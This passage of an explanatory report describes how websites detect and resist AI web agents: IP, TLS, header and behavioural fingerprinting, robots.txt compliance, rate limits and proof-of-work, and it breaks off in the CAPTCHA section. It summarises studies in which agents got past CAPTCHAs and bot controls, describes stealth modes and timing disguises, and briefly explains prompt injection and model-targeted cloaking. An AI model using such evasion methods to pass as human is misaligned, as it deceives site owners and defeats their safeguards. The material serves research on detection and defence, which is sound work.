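# Websites that resist AI agents, and what they mean for deploying agents

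## What is a web agent, and why do websites turn agents away?

A web agent is an AI system that uses a language model to operate websites for a person. It reads pages, clicks, types, fills in forms and sometimes buys things. Someone planning a trip can describe it in a sentence, and the agent will open an airline's site, enter the dates, sort through the fares and either stop at the payment page or go on and pay. Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, writes that AI agents have gone from reading the web to interacting with it in about two years, and that every major AI platform now has a browser with an agent in it. (The W3C is the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets many of the web's technical standards.)

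Many site owners do not want agents on their sites. Some block agents or charge them for access, and some lead them into decoy pages or show them different content from what people see. Outsiders also plant text on ordinary websites, hoping that a visiting agent will obey it.

### How a web agent works

Most agents share the same basic build, which Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, describe in a study of seven of them. A language model does the planning. It can call on a set of tools, such as clicking, typing or scrolling, and a system prompt (standing instructions that the agent's maker writes) governs how it goes about the job. The agent then runs in a loop:

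1. The browser loads a page, and the agent's software converts the state of that page into a form the model can take in.
2. The model receives this along with the user's request, and outputs a tool call: click this button, type this date into that field.
3. The software carries out the call in a real browser, usually through an automation framework or through the interface that Chrome offers to developers' programs.
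4. The page changes, and the loop starts again, until the model judges the task finished or hands control back to the user.

Agents differ mainly in the first step. Some read the page as code, through the Document Object Model, the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's HTML. Others work from annotated screenshots, and hybrid agents use both. An agent that reads code can pick up text that no person would see on the screen, which a pure screenshot agent would miss.

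The loop works well enough for everyday tasks. Wang and colleagues tested seven agents on a website they built without obstacles to agents. The agents had to book a flight through a form with date pickers and drop-down menus, find an item in a shop and add it to the cart, and read a forum thread and write a reply. All seven completed all three tasks, typically within three minutes, though the open-source agent Skyvern took up to ten to book the flight.

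Agents mostly use web pages designed for people, because programming interfaces built for machines are unlikely ever to exist at the scale of websites, and because the browser already handles logins, isolates sites from one another and gives a human a place to step in. Le Hegaret recalls that a year ago, people commonly expected agents to bypass the browser and reach services through those interfaces instead.

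How easily a website can detect an agent depends heavily on where the agent's browser runs. A cloud agent such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent uses a browser on the operator's servers, so its requests come from a data centre. A local agent works in the user's own browser, either as an extension (Claude for Chrome) or as part of the browser itself (Perplexity's Comet). Its requests come from a home internet connection, and the text its browser sends to identify itself is often the same as that of any other Chrome-like browser. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can tell such an agent from a person by those two traits alone.

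A local agent can also take over where its user has already signed in. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), a monthly count by a company that sells bot detection, hints that this is happening. In August, visits to account pages rose to 7.1% of agents' activity, while visits to login pages fell to 5.5%. HUMAN tentatively suggests that people prefer to sign in themselves and then let the agent manage the account. Lee and Elmore describe the same mix of human and agent activity from the site's side in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, a post for Cloudflare, whose network stands in front of more than 20% of the web and filters traffic for site owners. A single session can pass from human to agent and back, for instance when a shopper browses a store and leaves the checkout to an assistant, so neither "human" nor "bot" describes the whole session.

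### Crawlers, assistants and agents

Agents are the newest of four kinds of AI visitor. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collect pages in bulk to train new models. Search crawlers, such as Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot, build an index that an AI search product can use to answer questions. Assistants fetch pages in response to a user's request. For example, Perplexity-User may retrieve a few pages to help answer a question someone has asked Perplexity. These three only read pages, while an agent can also change things on the site, by placing an order, posting a comment or cancelling a booking.

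Site owners have reason to treat these differently, since a search crawler may bring readers later and a training crawler probably will not. But some crawlers serve more than one purpose. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, another Cloudflare post, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, and that crawlers with mixed purposes made up more than 36% of activity. Their main example is Google's crawler, which makes it hard for a site to appear in Google's search results while keeping its pages out of Google's AI products. Cloudflare has responded with a default policy that treats search, agent use and training separately. FutureCIO (2026) reported that the policy would apply to new customers from September 15, 2026.

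Websites have traditionally used a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from some or all of their pages. Compliance is voluntary, and some AI bots ignore the file or obey it only under certain conditions.

### Four parties and three conflicts

Four parties are involved when an agent opens a page. The user is the person the agent acts for. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent, often an AI company, though other businesses can run their own. The site is both the website and the owner who sets its rules. A third party is anyone else who can put content on the site, such as a reviewer, a marketplace seller or an advertiser.

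Websites can work against agents or their users in three ways. A site may defend itself against agents by detecting them, refusing them, charging them or feeding them junk. A site may let agents in but steer them for its own gain, for example by arranging a product page so that an agent picks the more profitable item. Or a third party may use a site to attack the agent's user, perhaps without the site owner's knowledge.

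That attack usually uses prompt injection, in which text or data that an agent reads makes it follow instructions from someone other than its user. The text can be in an ordinary web page or document, without the malicious code that older attacks on browsers needed. The damage depends on what the agent is authorized to do and how it handles content it should not trust.

These conflicts call for different responses from whoever deploys an agent. When a site refuses an agent, the user loses some time, but a hijacked agent may expose the user's private data. The conflicts can also overlap. One of the defences that Lee and Elmore announced for release towards the end of 2026 serves unwanted bots fake prices or stock levels, to spoil the data they collect. Lee and Elmore plan to give a shopping agent sent by a user a place in a queue instead. But if the site mistakes that agent for a scraper (a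 bot that copies data wholesale), a customer gets the fake price.

### How much traffic comes from agents

Published figures range from 0.2% to more than half of web traffic, mostly because they count different things. Almost all of them come from companies measuring their own networks, and many of those companies sell bot detection. In the W3C paper, Le Hegaret warns that each vendor sees a different slice of traffic, so the figures are not directly comparable, and that they underrepresent the Asia-Pacific region.

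The "more than half" figure comes from Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience*, posted on September 30, 2026. The figure covers all automated traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare's network, including crawlers and conventional bots, and the post describes AI agents as the fastest-growing part. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* explains that Cloudflare's public dashboard counts only requests for HTML pages, so the figure also leaves out video streaming, mobile apps, games and email. FutureCIO wrote that AI agents generate more than half of all web requests, which confuses agents with bots in general.

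AI agents are still a small share of website visitors. In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) classed 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days as agents and 44% as other bots. Excluding those other bots, about one visitor in 300 was an agent. Packer sells agent detection, so a low count runs against his commercial interest, but the count omits any agents his software mistook for people.

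Other counts use different denominators. Le Hegaret cites figures from the security company DataDome showing that AI of every kind, including crawlers, made 1.7% of all requests on its network in June 2026. HUMAN also reported 1.7%, but as agents' share of AI-driven traffic in 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. Ruishu Information, a Chinese security provider, is the outlier, putting agent-driven traffic on its own network at 8% to 12%, up from less than 1% at the start of 2025.

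Vendors agree that agent traffic is growing, though their figures differ. The W3C paper cites Cloudflare's finding that agents' daily requests rose by more than 1,700%, or about eighteenfold, in the year to September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports HUMAN's finding that traffic from agents that click and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold. Such large increases are easier to reach from a tiny base, but DataDome still recorded 41.5% growth in the third quarter alone, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*.

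The mix of agents visiting websites changes almost monthly. In August, Comet had the largest share of the agent traffic HUMAN counted, at 40.7%. By October its share had fallen to 3.6%, and Muse, a personal agent from Meta, sent 59% of all agent requests (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*). The kinds of pages agents visit have changed much less. Product and search pages received 80% of agent requests in August and 85% in October. Checkout and payment pages received only 2.1% in August. For now, people mostly use agents to look things up and compare them.

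### Why sites turn agents away

Websites' oldest complaint is lost income, and it began with crawlers. For decades sites let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent back visitors, who looked at advertisements and clicked on affiliate links (links that earn the site a commission). An AI system that answers the question itself sends back far fewer visitors. According to Weiss and colleagues, some of the most heavily crawled categories of site lost as much as 40% of their human traffic in under a year. They also count more than 50 licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but doubt that such deals will fully replace the lost revenue. Cloudflare sells the tools for blocking and charging crawlers, and a fall in traffic at heavily crawled sites does not prove that the crawling caused it. Agents raise the same concern about income, because an agent may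 visit a page without anyone seeing the advertisements.

For shops, the bigger loss may be the relationship with the customer. Retailers use what people browse to recommend products, sell placement to brands and bring buyers back. When an agent does the browsing, the retailer sees an intermediary instead of the person behind it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) aims to solve this problem. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet's shopping on Amazon's site.

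Server load is a real problem for websites, but most of it has little to do with agents. Galilee, Papper and Galloni found in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that even well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that have not changed since the last visit. Bernadette Meehan, head of the Wikimedia Foundation, has complained that scraping by AI companies "takes a toll on our infrastructure". If agents are one visitor in 500, load is a weak reason to refuse them and a better reason to refuse crawlers.

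Fraud is a stronger reason, because an agent doing its job looks a lot like a criminal's bot. It quickly signs in, fills in forms and pays without human help. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a marketplace where 414,210 visits disguised as AI agents were credential stuffing, the bulk testing of stolen passwords. A site that admitted agents based only on the name they gave would have let those visits in. Agents are also reaching sensitive pages. The fraud-prevention company Arkose Labs says more than 65% of its customers encountered them at logins, registrations, checkouts and similar points between July and September 2026, as reported by Lagonsin (2026) in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*. That fits with the low share of checkout visits in HUMAN's data, since Arkose's figure includes customers that had only a few such visits.

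Merchants also face disputed orders. Le Hegaret warns that users may not meaningfully consent to what an agent does for them, and lists liability among the issues browsers and agents will have to resolve. If an agent buys the wrong size or flight, the user can fairly say they never chose it, and the merchant may have to pay for the return or lose the sale. This expense is probably small today because so little agent traffic reaches checkout, but it would grow as people delegate more purchases.

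### Why other sites let agents in

An agent can also bring a sale. A hotel that turns agents away may lose bookings to one that admits them, and the same is true of any business that earns money from transactions rather than page views. Publishers, too, are increasingly adapting their content for both AI systems and human readers, according to Weiss and colleagues.

Cloudflare now sells to this side of the market too. Cloudflare's *Introducing Search for Agents* (November 25, 2026) describes a single switch that site owners can use to make their sites searchable by agents, which can then query an index instead of working through the pages one at a time. In October, Cloudflare (2026) described work with OpenAI to help AI systems find useful content and keep up with changes while making fewer wasted requests. Either approach would reduce the load on websites without turning agents away.

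Most websites show no sign of having chosen whether to admit or block agents. When DataDome sent ten kinds of automated test visitor to 21,491 popular websites, 65.3% let all ten through and only 2.4% had full protection (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). Some of the sites that let them through do so deliberately and many surely do so through neglect, but the test cannot distinguish the two. Among companies that pay for protection, blocking is rising fast. HUMAN's customers blocked 8.2% of agent traffic in April 2026 and 21.9% in August, according to PPC Land.

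Those percentages cover only the agents that HUMAN recognised. In the Arkose data, 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions had no verified identity.

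## How can a website tell that its visitor is an AI agent?

Some agents identify themselves, either in the text their browser sends with each request or with a cryptographic signature. Otherwise, the website has to infer what the visitor is, usually by fingerprinting. It collects many small technical and behavioural traits of the visitor and compares them with those of known browsers, bots and people.

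A site receives the visitor's network address first, then details of how its software sets up an encrypted connection, then the headers attached to its request. Once the page has loaded, a script can inspect the browser and record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. The site can check the address, connection details and headers before it sends any content, but they reveal little about an agent that uses an ordinary browser on a home connection.

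### IP address and network owner

Every request comes from an IP address, and commercial databases list which company owns that address and whether it belongs to a data centre. Few people browse from data centres, so a request from one looks suspicious.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested how much a visitor's IP address still reveals. In January and February 2026 they sent six agents and some older bots to a small website of their own, and also visited it by hand. ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, always arrived from a single network, and a database listed 88% of its addresses as belonging to data centres. Two other cloud agents, Skyvern and Browser Use, were much harder to identify by address because they used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Each arrived from more than 30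 networks, and the database listed only 1% to 2% of their addresses as data-centre ones. Agents running on the researchers' own computers had the researchers' addresses.

The researchers then used labelled examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to identify the tool behind each visit. It was right 59.6% of the time using only the network address and its owner.

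An obvious bot can also get through if it comes from a trusted IP address. Cloudflare's free bot controls let through simple download scripts that openly identified themselves, and Fayolle and colleagues think this was because the requests came from a university.

### The TLS handshake

Before a secure page loads, the visitor's software and the server agree on how to encrypt the connection, in an exchange called the TLS handshake. The visitor's software starts by sending a list of the encryption methods and optional features it supports. This list differs between Chrome, Firefox and a Python script. A widely used tool called JA4 condenses the list into a short code, which a site can use to detect a Python script that identifies itself as Chrome.

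This works badly on an agent that drives a real copy of Chrome, because Chrome itself produces the handshake. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, local agents often had the same JA4 code as a person using Chrome on the same machine. The classifier identified the right tool only 45.4% of the time from the handshake alone. It did better with cloud agents, and it identified ChatGPT Agent every time because no other tool in the study shared its code. Using the address as well as the handshake raised the classifier's overall accuracy to 80.6%.

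Part of the handshake depends on the computer the agent runs on. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded six agents on a test site and found that they fell into two groups according to the order in which they preferred encryption methods. Chrome changes this order depending on whether the computer has hardware that speeds up AES, a common encryption method. An operator could therefore change an agent's handshake just by moving the agent to different servers.

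### HTTP headers

Each request carries headers, which contain details such as the browser's name and version and the user's preferred languages. Visitors can set most headers to whatever they like, so a site learns more from contradictions between headers than from any single one. In the data from Kang and colleagues, 89% of Browser Use's requests combined headers in ways that no real browser would, and 93% of requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, named different browsers in different headers.

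The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were even easier to detect because they identified their browser as "headless" Chrome, which runs without a visible window. Skyvern's headers looked almost like those of a person's browser.

All of these giveaways come from the setup of the agent's browser, so an operator can correct them in an update. An extension such as Claude for Chrome doesn't have them, because it sends the headers of the user's own browser.

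### Browser fingerprint

Once a page has loaded, a script can ask the browser for its screen size, fonts, number of processor cores, plug-ins and permissions. The combination is often rare enough to recognise, even though each value may be common. Cloud agents stand out because operators tend to run them on many near-identical virtual machines. Fayolle et al. and Wang et al. both found ChatGPT Agent reporting a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, an unusual combination for a laptop.

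A local agent has the fingerprint of its user's computer. When Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's Atlas browser, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome on the same Mac, the three produced identical fingerprints, and the researchers' classifier distinguished them no better than chance.

Fayolle and colleagues had more success, with a classifier that was right 93.1% of the time from the browser's traits and 99.3% when it could also use addresses and handshakes. But the human visitors in that study were the researchers, browsing by hand on two Linux computers that also ran the local agents. Using the same computers made the comparison between person and agent fair, though it meant the study covered hardly any variety in hardware.

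### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

An agent running in someone's own browser has the same IP address, TLS handshake and browser fingerprint as that person, but most agents operate the page in ways no person would.

Wang and colleagues measured the difference with FP-Agent, a classifier they trained on recordings of their flight, shopping and forum tasks. They ran each of seven agents (Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern) 1,000 times on a decoy website. They also recruited 56 undergraduates, who did the same tasks on their own computers in 546 recorded sessions. Every visitor got a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew which agent or person had produced each recording.

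The researchers extracted 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features, such as the average pause between keystrokes, from each session. They trained classifiers on 80% of the sessions and tested them on the other 20%. Each classifier had to label a session as human or as one of the seven agents.

The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A high score means the classifier finds most members of a class and rarely puts anything else in it. The last three columns come from a harder test, in which the classifier trained on two tasks and then had to recognise visitors doing the third.

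| Features used | All tasks in training | New task: forum | New task: flights | New task: shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On familiar tasks, behaviour distinguished agents from people, and one agent from another, almost perfectly. Pointer movement was one of the clearest signs. A person's pointer travels across the page, while all seven agents' pointers jumped to the target at the moment of the click.

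The agents also entered text differently from the students. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text, and Claude for Chrome normally filled in fields through code, without keystrokes. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys, but with average gaps of under 10 milliseconds. The students typed far more slowly and less regularly, and they often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

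Agents also scrolled in jumps, some going directly to the item they wanted and others moving down the page in short bursts. The students' scrolling was usually longer and more varied, although ChatGPT Agent scrolled further than they did. (A click on a link that people cannot see is another behavioural sign, and a later section covers such decoys.)

The drop on new tasks matters more for real websites than the near-perfect scores in the first column. A classifier using only behaviour scored 0.63 on the flight form, which it had never seen, so it had partly learned how agents handle particular pages. Adding browser features kept the score at 0.93 or above. But these features benefit most from laboratory conditions, because the same computers appear in both training and testing. The students used their own laptops and the local agents used the laboratory's, so a classifier can do well just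 by recognising the laboratory's machines. Wang and colleagues caution that people and agents may share browser fingerprints in practice, although none did in their data.

FP-Agent also takes time to reach its full accuracy. With behaviour alone, its accuracy stopped improving after about three minutes, roughly when most agents had finished. With browser features as well, it levelled off after about one minute. To refuse an agent before it places an order, a site may have to decide on weaker evidence.

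### What existing protections caught

Wang and colleagues also tested a widely used product, Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots, against the same seven agents. FP-Agent recognised all seven, but Cloudflare blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from servers belonging to Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those companies' agents still completed the tasks.

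This comparison favours FP-Agent, which was trained on those seven agents on the same site. Cloudflare's free controls rely heavily on lists of known bots, and the test came before Cloudflare launched its behavioural detector. Still, the "Block AI Bots" setting stopped only one of the seven agents, and a site owner might reasonably have expected it to stop more.

Fayolle and colleagues tested a wider range of protections, alone and in combination: robots.txt, a filter on browser names, Google's reCAPTCHA, a CAPTCHA from Prosopo, and Anubis, which makes a visitor's computer do a small calculation before it gets the page. They also tested Cloudflare's free bot controls and its CAPTCHA replacement, Turnstile. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, passed all of them, as did Claude for Chrome when it ran on the model Sonnet 4.5.

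Robots.txt, the name filter and Anubis stopped none of the six agents. The Prosopo CAPTCHA was the most effective check, and only OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Agent ever got past it. Turnstile then left ChatGPT Agent waiting on a verification page. Most of the models behind these agents date from 2025, and newer models would probably get past the checks at least as easily.

Several agents have a "stealth" mode that is supposed to hide automation, but it often made them easier to detect. Browser Use passed reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's free bot controls in its normal cloud mode, but both blocked it in stealth mode. Stealth mode had switched its traffic from home connections to data-centre addresses with a poor reputation, and Fayolle and colleagues could not tell whether this was deliberate or a set-up mistake.

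Crawl4AI, a tool built mainly for collecting web pages, has a stealth mode that replaced some of the browser's real properties with false ones, which contradicted the properties it left unchanged. ReCAPTCHA and Turnstile blocked the stealth version but let the ordinary one through. Stealth mode did help against Cloudflare's free bot controls, which stopped only the ordinary version. Overall, though, an unmodified browser on a home connection avoided detection better than a modified one.

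### Recognising the agent and the model

A site may want to know which agent is visiting, for instance to admit one company's agent and refuse another's. To test for this, Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each through seven pages designed to reveal differences between the agents. They also compared the agents with 30 people and three traditional crawlers. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel. Only two of the agents, AutoGen and Browser Use, clicked it. Both read the page's underlying structure, which includes the hidden button.

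The classifier told the six agents and the people apart without error using behaviour alone. Network traits were much less reliable. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had nearly the same handshakes and headers, and the classifier never identified Google's Gemini correctly from either. After three requests, when there was still little behaviour to record, all the traits together gave an F1 score of just over 0.6.

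This experiment's data on humans is limited. To protect their privacy, all 30 participants used the researchers' laptop, so the "human" network traits came from a single computer. When the researchers removed features that could identify a particular machine, the F1 score for recognising people by their handshake fell from 0.97 to 0.84.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, went further and tried to identify the language model inside the agent. They gave 14 models the same harness, the software that connects a model to a browser, and had them answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. A script recorded each model's clicks, typing and scrolling, along with their timing. The most recognisable model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, reached an F1 score of 0.96 on one set of questions. The least recognisable, GLM-4.6V-Flash, scored 0.45 on one of the shopping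 sets, where guessing would give about 0.07.

Timing was the best clue. Models differ in how long they pause before acting and in how much those pauses vary. A site needs to record many events to detect these differences. The average F1 score was 0.27 after 10 events and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 for complete sessions.

A classifier trained on sessions from one harness did little better than chance on another, but training on both brought its F1 score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A site would therefore need sample sessions from every pairing of model and harness it wanted to recognise. It would also have to handle models that weren't in its training data. The classifier could usually flag these somewhat better than chance. With Seed-2.0-Lite, however, it did worse than chance on three of the four task sets, even though that model was the easiest to identify when it was in the training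 data.

For the agent's user, this is mostly a security problem. A hostile site that knows which model an agent runs on can choose an attack that works on that model and show it only to agents that use it, a form of cloaking that later sections cover. The study assumes, though, that the site already knows its visitor is an agent.

### Precursor, a detector in use

Cloudflare's Precursor brings behavioural detection to ordinary websites. It began rolling out to all customers on July 13, 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Precursor Detects Bots and AI Agents Through Continuous Behavioral Analysis* (2026) describes Precursor as part of a shift away from one-time checks such as CAPTCHAs. An agent can often pass a single check, but acting like a person for a whole visit is harder.

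Elmore and Wolters, in *Introducing Precursor*, explain how it works:

1. Cloudflare adds a small script to the site's pages as they pass through its network.
2. The script records pointer movement, the rhythm of typing (but not which keys), which part of the page is active, and whether the page is visible. It sends these records to Cloudflare at regular intervals.
3. Programs on Cloudflare's servers look for signs of automation and compare the records with each other.
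4. The results adjust the visitor's bot score, which the site can use to let the visitor continue, issue a challenge or block it.

The comparison in the third step can reveal an agent whose individual actions look normal. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the examples of pointer movement while the page is hidden and typing while no text field is selected. Reloading the page does not help the agent, because the record covers the whole session.

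Precursor also checks whether the pointer moves as if a human hand were controlling it. People tend to move a pointer in arcs because the hand pivots at the wrist, and they overshoot, correct the movement and tremble slightly. Automated pointers often move in straight lines or mathematically perfect curves. A programmer can add random noise to the movement, but Elmore and Wolters argue that the result still does not match human rhythm over a full session.

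Lee and Elmore counted 206 million Precursor evaluations across 73,438 zones (a zone is roughly one website) in one 24-hour period soon after its launch. They found that suspicious behaviour often began mid-session, where a check at the login page would miss it.

Precursor's accuracy is unclear because neither post gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The academic studies suggest the approach can work, since Precursor collects much the same kind of evidence as FP-Agent. But the visitors it checks include people on phones, who have no mouse, and people who navigate by keyboard or let a password manager fill in forms. These people don't produce the same pointer movements and keystrokes as the students did.

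### How many people a detector flags by mistake

Even with an accurate detector, many of the flagged sessions can be people if agents are rare. Suppose a site has a million sessions, and 2% of them are agents. That is 20,000 agents and 980,000 people. A detector that catches 95% of agents will flag 19,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of people, that adds 9,800, so 34% of the 28,800 flagged sessions are people.

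The share varies a lot with the assumptions. In each row below, the detector still catches 95% of agents, and every other session comes from a person.

| Agents among sessions | People wrongly flagged | Agents flagged | People flagged | People among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 19,000 | 980 | 5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 19,000 | 26,460 | 58% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1,900 | 9,980 | 84% |

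The last row uses Packer's estimate that one visitor in 500 is an agent. On a site like that, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would mostly flag customers.

A perfect score in a laboratory does not rule out the 2.7% in the third row. A detector that wrongly flags 2.7% of people would still have a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors on 109 human sessions, which is about a fifth of FP-Agent's 546 student sessions. With the 30 people in the study by Kang and colleagues, a detector that wrongly flags almost 10% of people would have the same chance. These calculations treat each session as independent, but each student contributed several, so the uncertainty for FP-Agent is larger.

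A site owner can lower the false-alarm rate by demanding stronger evidence, but will then miss more agents. How much evidence to demand depends on what happens to flagged visitors. An extra confirmation step takes a person only a few seconds, so a site can impose it on the wrong people fairly often. But if flagged visitors lose their orders or see false prices, one customer in every three flagged visitors is far too many.

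Cloudflare's system allows this kind of distinction. Lee and Elmore explain that it labels some requests "definitely automated" because they match known bot fingerprints, and others "likely automated" based on a predictive score. A site can reserve its harshest response for the first group.

### Can agents learn to pass as people?

The agents in these studies were mostly not trying to hide. Wang and colleagues found no sign that the ones they tested actively avoid detection in their standard form. Their pointers jump because that is the simplest way to program a click, and their text appears all at once because pasting is quick. An operator could change both behaviors.

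Whether a Claude agent uses keystrokes can depend on the product and its instructions. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude for Chrome, it normally filled in fields without keystrokes, but it typed when they told it to. Kang and colleagues tested a different Claude agent, which pressed 40 to 70 keys per session. A detector that identified Claude by its missing keystrokes would have missed it in both cases where it typed. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the same agents, and they expect its accuracy to fall as agents change.

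However, simple disguises do not work for long against a detector that is regularly retrained. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between an agent's actions, their classifier's accuracy dropped sharply. After they retrained it on delayed sessions, it recovered most of that accuracy by relying more on what the agent clicked and less on when. The same thing happened when they told all the models to follow one fixed browsing procedure. On one set of shopping tasks, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining.

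That favours the defender only if the defender can get labelled examples of the new disguise. The researchers had these because they made the disguise themselves. A real site doesn't have labels for its visitors, and the best-disguised agents are the least likely to appear in its training data.

Kang and colleagues argue that a full imitation of a human visitor would be hard. Behaviour is difficult to fake, they say, and the TLS handshake is more difficult still, because an agent would have to rebuild part of the browser. They did not test this. Their point about the handshake also applies better to scripts that pretend to be Chrome than to agents that use Chrome, which produce the right handshake automatically. A local agent mainly has human behaviour left to imitate.

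Cloudflare expects that it will have to keep adapting. Lee and Elmore write that bots now change within hours or even minutes, while Cloudflare used to update its predictive model in numbered versions. Cloudflare's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), posted on August 31, announced a replacement that learns continuously from live traffic and issues "disposable" rules. The aim is to make automated attacks too expensive to sustain.

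Making bots take longer to imitate a person works well against someone who tests millions of stolen passwords or copies a whole catalogue, because a few extra seconds per visit add up. It works much less well against a personal agent that books a single flight. The agent's user will hardly notice if it takes another minute to move the mouse like a person, and its operator has to write that code only once for all users.

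Many operators may never bother to disguise their agents, because being recognised can be useful. Since November, Cloudflare has let site owners see and control visits from personal agents, as it announced in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026). Its dashboard lists the agents that visit a site and counts the requests from each, according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026). If a site owner can see that an agent brings in bookings, the agent's operator has little reason to disguise it.

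## What happens when a site blocks, challenges or charges agents?

A site owner who detects an agent can ask it to stay away, slow it down, set it a test, charge it or block it. Asking takes almost no effort but works only if the agent's operator cooperates. The stricter measures work without cooperation, but they do more harm when the site owner mistakes a customer for a bot.

### Robots.txt

Robots.txt dates from 1994. Site owners can use it to ask bots to stay off certain pages and to wait a minimum time between requests, called a crawl delay. The file is easy to write and human visitors never notice it, but an owner who wants to exclude only certain bots has to keep an up-to-date list of their names.

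In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University measured how well bots comply with a site's robots.txt file. They changed the file on one busy university site every two weeks. The first version allowed nearly everything. The second specified a 30-second delay, the third limited most bots to one section, and the fourth closed the whole site to most bots. Eight bots, mostly from search engines, kept their access throughout.

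The table shows the share of requests that complied, with busier bots counting for more. For the delay, it shows the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds.

| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100.0% |
| AI training crawlers | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
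| Search engine crawlers | 77.7% | 36.5% | 18.6% |
| Search-ranking analysis bots | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| Headless browsers | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |

The delay figures overstate compliance, because many bots already waited 30 seconds without being asked, and a bot that came only once counted as compliant. The last column, which covers the period when the site was closed to the bots, is a better test. OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot requested nothing except robots.txt. ByteDance doesn't promise that its Bytespider will obey the file, and it complied 2.8% of the time. Applebot complied only 4.3% of the time, although Apple does promise that it will obey.

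The "AI assistants" row contains only one bot, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, so the row's scores are that bot's scores. ChatGPT-User ignored the rule limiting it to one section of the site, then perfectly obeyed the rule closing the whole site, which is odd for a bot that follows robots.txt.

Some bots that appear to ignore robots.txt may be impostors using a well-known bot's name. Also, 15 of 47 bots never requested the file while the site was closed. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked it within a week, so stricter rules may take a long time to have any effect.

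The study dates from early 2025 and has no category for web agents. The closest category is headless browsers, which were mostly scrapers that did not identify themselves. When Fayolle and colleagues tested six agents a year later, robots.txt stopped none of them. Robots.txt is useful mainly against training crawlers from companies that have promised to obey it.

### Rate limits and proof-of-work

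A rate limit caps how many requests a visitor can make in a given time. The site counts requests from each IP address or account and answers those over the limit with HTTP status 429, "Too Many Requests". This protects a server from a crawler, but an agent that opens a dozen pages for one person may never reach the limit. People who share an IP address, such as colleagues in an office or customers of the same VPN, can reach it through normal use.

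Proof-of-work makes each visit require some computing time. In a tool such as Anubis, the site sends the browser a random string of characters. A script adds a number to the string and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking code. The script tries different numbers until the code starts with enough zeros. If each character in the code has 16 possible values and the first four must be zeros, this takes 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts on average. The site can check the answer by running the hash function once.

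If a proof-of-work puzzle takes one second to solve, a crawler that must solve it for each of a million pages needs about 278 hours of computing, while an agent that visits one shop is delayed by a second. Proof-of-work can therefore discourage bulk copying and still let agents through, as Anubis did with all six agents in the test by Fayolle and colleagues. The puzzle also affects human visitors, since an old phone may take several times as long as a new laptop to solve it, and a browser with JavaScript turned off cannot solve it at all.

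### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as dragging a piece into a gap or clicking icons in a given order. Sites often require one before a user can log in, create an account or check out.

In May 2025, people solved 93.3% of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a test with 20 kinds of CAPTCHA, and every AI agent tested scored far lower.

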